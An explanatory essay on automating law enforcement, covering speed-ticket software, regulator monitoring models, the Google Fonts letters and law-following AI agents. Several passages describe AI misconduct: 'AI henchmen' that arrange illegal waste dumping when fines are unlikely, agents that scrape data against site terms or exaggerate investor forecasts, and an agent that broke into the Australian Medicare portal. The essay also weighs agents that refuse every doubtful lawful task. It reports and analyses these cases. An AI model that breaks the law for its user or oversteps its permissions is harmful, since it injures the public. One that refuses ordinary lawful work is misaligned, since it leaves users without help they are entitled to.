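
### Turning a speed limit into code

Charging the right amount also requires counting the violations, which is harder to program than it seems. Lisa Shay, an engineer at the US Military Academy at West Point, and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with 52 programmers. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, a sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer independently wrote software to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The results for the same drive ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

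The programmers, computer science students at West Point, were split into three groups. One had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. The third received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, which reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that some students, particularly those applying the letter of the law, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would.

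The programmers had to decide when one offense ends and the next begins. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and the car stays above the limit for ten minutes. That could be one offense or 600, and at $100 each the driver owes either $100 or $60,000. This question had rarely come up under speeding laws, because an officer with a radar gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket. Even with cruise control set exactly at the limit, the car sometimes exceeded it on hills, so a program without any tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to obey.

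The students were not lawyers and had two weeks, so a careful agency would presumably get more consistent results. But legal training alone may not be enough. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* describes a later experiment in which lawyers and programmers turned a statute into an advice tool, and its preliminary results also varied considerably. Today's AI models can read a statute without anyone translating it into code, but they would still have to choose between counting one offense and 600 if the statute doesn't specify which.

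Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. All but one said no, and she would agree if she could add a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

### More cases without less harm

A company can respond to enforcement by changing its product just enough that the regulator has to start again, while a driver facing a speed camera can only slow down or pay. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that chooses how well to monitor a firm, and a firm that decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches the firm, it imposes a fine, which is capped by law. The firm can then stop, or pay to redesign the practice into a new violation that the regulator has to detect afresh.

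Suppose a deceptive subscription page earns a company $100,000 a month. The maximum fine is $300,000, and a redesign costs $200,000. The first version is worth launching if it earns more than the $300,000 fine. Each later version has to earn more than $500,000, because the company also pays for the redesign.

| Average time until detection | Earnings per version | Company's best choice | Cases for the regulator |
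|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $1,000,000 | Redesign every time | 1.2 a year |
| 6 months | $600,000 | Redesign every time | 2 a year |
| 4 months | $400,000 | Stop after the first fine | 1 in total |
| 2 months | $200,000 | Obey from the start | None |

If the regulator buys software that cuts detection from ten months to six, its caseload rises by two thirds, but customers are no better off because the company always has a deceptive page running. Jin and colleagues call this congestion. Monitoring starts to reduce harm only when the regulator invests enough to cut detection time past a threshold, which is five months in this example. If the company also uses AI and lowers the cost of a redesign to $50,000, each later version needs to earn only $350,000, so a company that had stopped redesigning when detection took four months starts again.

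Human review is another bottleneck. Suppose software screens a million transactions, of which 1,000 are illegal. It flags 90% of the illegal ones and, by mistake, 1% of the legal ones. Reviewers would have to check 10,890 flagged transactions to find the 900 that are illegal.

flags = 900 + 9,990 = 10,890

About 8% of the flags are correct, so staff who can review 1,000 of them will find about 83 violations. If the software caught every illegal transaction but flagged as many legal ones as it does now, the staff would find 91. If it kept its current 90% detection rate but flagged only 0.1% of legal transactions, they would find about 474. An agency in this position should therefore spend its money on reducing false alarms.

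The model fits software companies well because they can change a page overnight. It fits less well where redesign is slow, as with a factory's drainage, or where officials can do more than issue fines. A regulator that could require the company to get approval for its next design would end the cycle without better monitoring.

### The Google Fonts letters

Private parties can also automate enforcement. Many websites display text in fonts that each visitor's browser downloads from Google, which reveals the visitor's internet address to the company. In January 2022 a court in Munich held that this violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and awarded the plaintiff €100. Hardly anyone would go to court for that amount, but a lawyer in Austria used software to find websites that loaded fonts this way and sent their operators letters that demanded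 €190 and threatened to sue.

Merane and Stremitzer (2025), in *Automated Private Enforcement*, measured the effect using a sample of 1,517,429 websites in 32 European countries over two years. They compared the change in Austria with the change elsewhere to avoid crediting the lawyer with a Europe-wide trend. Within three months, non-compliance in Austria fell by 22.7 percentage points, or nearly half.

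One lawyer probably had such a large effect partly because obeying was easy. An operator can store the font on its own server in a few minutes. A rule that required a company to give up its advertising income would meet more resistance. *Toward Compliance Zero* (Ohm, 2025) considers the possibility that AI will eliminate the costs of regulatory compliance. If that happens, the Austrian result might become more typical.

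The letters probably improved compliance much more than privacy, because a font request reveals very little compared with advertisers' tracking. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) cite the study in a warning that comprehensive monitoring could cause rarely enforced rules to be applied more aggressively than legislators intended. But weak enforcement can also make a law less effective. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study that loaded the same popular websites from ten places around the world and found that European privacy law reduced tracking, mostly in the two jurisdictions where regulators bring cases.

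### Whether perfect enforcement would bring fairness or repeal

*AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Penney and Schneier, 2023) describes a hypothetical government whose AI tells people all day how to comply with the law in their exact situation, and uses any disobedience as evidence against them. Penney and Schneier fear that nobody could check the system's reasoning. Defendants have already struggled for years to get access to the software in breathalyzers. Penney and Schneier also expect people to avoid saying or doing lawful things when an official message seems to warn against it, an effect Penney has found in research on personalized legal threats.

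Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, propose deliberately keeping some inefficiency in enforcement. They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can automate all three by photographing the car, looking up its owner and mailing the ticket. They argue that a city that automates one stage should preserve or add human judgment in another, such as by having an officer decide which photographs deserve a ticket. Their main reason is that legislators wrote many laws assuming officials would be lenient.

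Others would welcome the end of that leniency. A camera records the sheriff's cousin like any other driver. If the law began to punish influential people as often as everyone else, they might use their influence to repeal bad rules. *Speed Limit* (2023) argues more modestly that it might be rational to raise a limit where many otherwise law-abiding drivers exceed it and few crashes have occurred, and that officials should intensively enforce limits that are really necessary.

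Stricter enforcement has only sometimes led to changes in the law. When cameras made traffic enforcement much stricter, the public often turned against the cameras and left the rule alone. Texas banned red-light cameras in 2019, but running a red light is still illegal there. Zurich removed a traffic camera that had generated millions in fines. Illinois, however, amended its biometric law after mass litigation. One difference is that drivers could get relief through a return to weak enforcement, while Illinois employers could not stop private lawyers from suing and had to get the statute changed. Strict enforcement seems more likely to force legal reform when no one can easily end the enforcement itself.

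Rulemakers may also decline to automate a rule exactly as they wrote it. *Inside Baseball* (2026) studies the cameras that Major League Baseball uses to judge whether a pitch passed through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as a space above home plate whose height depends on the batter's stance. The cameras check only a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, sized by the batter's height, and they overrule the umpire only when a player challenges a call. *Inside Baseball* calls these differences deliberate. The league controls its own rules and has excellent sensors. If it still doesn't want enforcement to the letter, legislatures may not want it either for rules that matter less to them than the wording suggests.

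### Cheap detection and the choice of targets

Automated detection would treat people equally only if everyone the software catches faces a penalty. An agency could automate detection and still let officials choose whom to pursue, which might be worse than the present system.

Suppose an official would like to charge one of five political opponents, and that each has a 5% chance of having committed an offense that investigators could prove. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is

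1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

Now suppose software keeps a record of everyone's minor violations, so that each opponent has a 60% chance of a provable one. The chance becomes

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

The office may bring no more cases than before, and its statistics might look the same. But Jackson's prosecutor would no longer need to search the law books, because the software would already have searched them.

Hartzog and colleagues' proposal doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. If software detects violations and a person decides which ones to punish, that person has more power than an officer who could find only a few. Their proposal works better if the inefficiency comes earlier, so that the government doesn't record most minor violations. A legislature could also require agencies to delete any record they haven't acted on within a month, or to choose at random which of several similar cases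 to pursue.

The records could also help defendants, because a complete log would list the people whom prosecutors had spared. The defendants in *Armstrong* could not produce such a list. But defendants would first have to persuade a court to let them see the log. If a law made anonymous totals public, defendants could see those without a court's permission.

Officials also control the settings of a system that treats every case alike. Chicago has traffic cameras at close to 300 locations. The city's most recent expansion of camera enforcement came mainly from lowering the speed that triggers a ticket rather than from installing more cameras, according to The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists*. In March 2021, the threshold fell from 10 miles an hour over the limit to 6. Whoever chose the new threshold affected more drivers than any police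 officer could, without deciding any individual case. The cameras don't consider a driver's race, but they still disproportionately ticketed Black and Latino motorists. Wide, fast streets encourage speeding, and some neighborhoods have more of them.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Detection matters less if AI agents don't break the law in the first place. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and obey a law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good.

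Suppose a factory can pay $50,000 to dispose of its waste legally or dump it in a river for free. The fine for dumping is $2 million, and the chance of being caught is 1%, so the expected penalty is $20,000. An AI henchman that has to minimize costs will arrange the dumping. A human manager might do the same, but many wouldn't, because they would be ashamed or afraid of prison. The henchman has neither reason to hold back, and it can calculate the odds better than most managers. A law-following agent would pay for the disposal or tell the manager that it won't arrange anything else.

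Better detection would also change what the henchman does. If the chance of being caught rose to 5%, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and legal disposal would be cheaper. For private companies, detecting violations and building AI to obey the law are therefore partly substitutes. For governments they often aren't, because officials may have legal immunity or hope for a pardon, so better detection would barely raise the penalty they expect. This is the main reason O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government. An order that once needed the cooperation of hundreds of civil servants, some of whom might refuse, could instead go to AI agents that always comply.

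They want these agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, such as "core parts of constitutional and criminal law", but are less sure about requiring this for ordinary private uses. They prefer law to a developer's own moral principles partly because elected legislatures made it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

Their proposal would also impose legal duties on the agent itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a founder today who tells one agent to research a market and another to write a pitch for investors. The first could copy data in breach of a website's terms and the second could exaggerate the forecasts, although the founder asked for neither. If the law bound agents, a court could say that an agent had broken a rule without first identifying a guilty person. Many crimes depend on intent, so courts would need a way to judge an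 agent's intent. Most participants at the 2025 workshop favored some version of attributing to an AI system whatever intentions best explain and predict its behavior, according to the proceedings. By that test, the agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal might well have intended to get in, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

Some participants objected that blaming the agent could distract from the company that built it. This concern is serious because an agent has no money to pay a fine and nothing to lose by going to prison. The proposal makes more sense as a standard for judging the developer, who would be at fault for selling an agent that breaks the law too often. Others thought that a fair process would require giving agents some rights, such as the right to raise a defense. The proceedings accept this but predict that agents will need far fewer rights than people.

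AI companies already instruct their agents to obey the law, and one of OpenAI's models earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025. But legal knowledge doesn't make an agent follow the law. The agent behind the Medicare breach lacked the usual safeguards, so the breach is better evidence of what a capable agent may do without them than of how well they work.

### How strictly an agent should obey

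In a passage that the Institute for Law & AI quotes, O'Keefe and colleagues say an AI agent should refuse an action that "runs an undue risk of violating the law", which permits some risk. Lawyers often can't say for certain what a statute covers until a court rules. An agent that refused every doubtful task would turn down a teacher who wanted to copy a page for class. One that consulted a human lawyer about every legal question would be too slow to be much use.

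Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder, because so many agents will be taking it. Suppose an agent may act whenever it thinks there is less than a 5% chance that a court would find the action illegal. A single agent that takes a 4% risk will probably stay within the law. If a million agents take that risk on a million unrelated questions, they will break the law about 40,000 times. If they all face the same question, there is a 4% chance that all million actions are illegal. The limit should presumably also depend on the harm, since a 4% chance of killing someone is far more serious than a 4% chance of a parking violation.

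Unenforced laws are the hardest case. The workshop proceedings conclude from the literature on perfect enforcement that AI agents should probably not obey the law "perfectly", at least for many laws. An agent that fully obeyed the written law would refuse to do the accounts for a state-licensed marijuana shop in Colorado, because federal law still bans marijuana sales. It might also refuse to book a hotel room for an affair in a state where adultery is still a crime.

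An agent told to ignore laws that officials don't enforce would start calculating the chance of punishment, as a henchman would. It would also be applying its own version of desuetude, and would have treated the Illinois biometric law as dead in 2014. A better rule might have the agent look for a public decision by someone with authority, such as a state license or Congress's ban on spending money to interfere with medical marijuana, and give no weight to how few people get caught. That rule would cover the marijuana shop but probably not the affair. For minor laws like the one the affair breaks, the designer could let the agent warn the user and leave the choice to them.

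The agent also has to interpret the laws it does follow. One question in the proceedings is whether it should follow a statute's text or its purpose. Judges still disagree about this, as they did in the *Yates* fish case, so a developer that chose either method would be taking a side. Unlike a judge's ruling, the developer's choice would take effect immediately in every copy of the agent and could not be appealed.

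According to Robohub, Hartzog told the 2013 robotics conference that perfect prevention is even more problematic than perfect enforcement. Someone who is ticketed or arrested can still challenge the law in court, as Estelle Griswold did after her arrest in New Haven. If people depended on agents for most practical tasks, and the agents refused to help with anything illegal, people would find it harder to bring a test case or show that a forbidden practice is harmless. This is a small problem for now, because people can still do most things without an agent.

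Law-following agents could also limit the selective enforcement that easy detection makes possible. If an official in a prosecutor's office asked an agent to look for crimes by someone because that person had criticized the governor, the agent should refuse. But an official who understood this would leave out the reason and ask for a routine search of twenty names. The agent could then prevent the abuse only if it had instructions to ask why those people were on the list.

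### Whether a driverless car should speed

Companies already have to make these choices for self-driving cars. Suppose traffic on a freeway is moving at 75 miles an hour and the limit is 65. On a 30-mile trip, a car that keeps to the limit arrives less than four minutes later than the others. If there are 20 cars per mile in the next lane, about 90 of them will pass it on the way, and drivers who come up behind it will have to brake or change lanes. A car that keeps up with traffic avoids most of that friction, but in a crash it carries a third more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed:

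(75 ÷ 65)² = 1.33

In 2014 the head of software for Google's self-driving cars said that they were allowed to go up to 10 miles an hour over the speed limit when the traffic around them did, because driving more slowly could be dangerous. The project later became Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service and now generally programs its cars to stay within posted limits. It began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025.

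Waymo's cars don't obey every rule. They received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software after cars in Austin repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Those violations seem to be mostly errors or compromises over where to stop, whereas speeding would be a written policy that a lawyer could show to a jury after a crash.

Tesla leaves more of the decision to its customers. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, requires a person to supervise, and that person is responsible for any ticket. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. In October 2025 it introduced a faster driving mode, "Mad Max", and owners soon posted videos of their cars going well above the speed limit. The same month, federal safety regulators opened an investigation of about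 2.9 million vehicles over reports that the system had run red lights and committed other violations.

The two companies' incentives explain much of this difference. Waymo is legally the driver, and it needs permits from state officials to operate. Tesla sells cars to people who want to get home quickly and who will pay the fine if police stop them. Software that speeds is easier for Tesla to sell because the customer is liable for the speeding. The companies also differ in technology and engineering culture, so incentives may not be the whole explanation.

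For now, a driverless car should probably keep to the speed limit and stay in the right-hand lane, where California law already requires slower traffic to drive. It could briefly exceed the limit to avoid a collision. The case for matching the speed of speeding traffic is strongest when there are few driverless cars. Once they make up a tenth of the traffic, they start to set the pace for the drivers behind them.

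Building in the usual tolerance would also change the law, unlike an officer's leniency. Drivers now have to guess how much speeding police will overlook, and the uncertainty restrains some of them. A regulator that approved software to drive at 70 in a 65 zone would have to put the tolerance in writing, and people who drive their own cars could fairly ask why the sign still said 65. The state should raise the posted limit to 70 if that speed is safe.

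Until 2026, police in California could give a driverless car a parking ticket but could not cite it for a moving violation, because the ticket had to name a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a drunk-driving checkpoint and could only report it to the company. Since July 1, 2026, state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine, but the department can investigate and restrict the company's permit, for example by limiting how many cars it runs or where they may go.

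A human driver who makes an illegal U-turn may pay a fine of a couple of hundred dollars. A single notice costs Waymo almost nothing, but a pattern of them could threaten its business in the state. This seems sensible for a company whose cars all run the same software, since one mistake may be a sign of thousands more. Enforcement still depends on an officer seeing the violation, even though each car continuously records its own speed.
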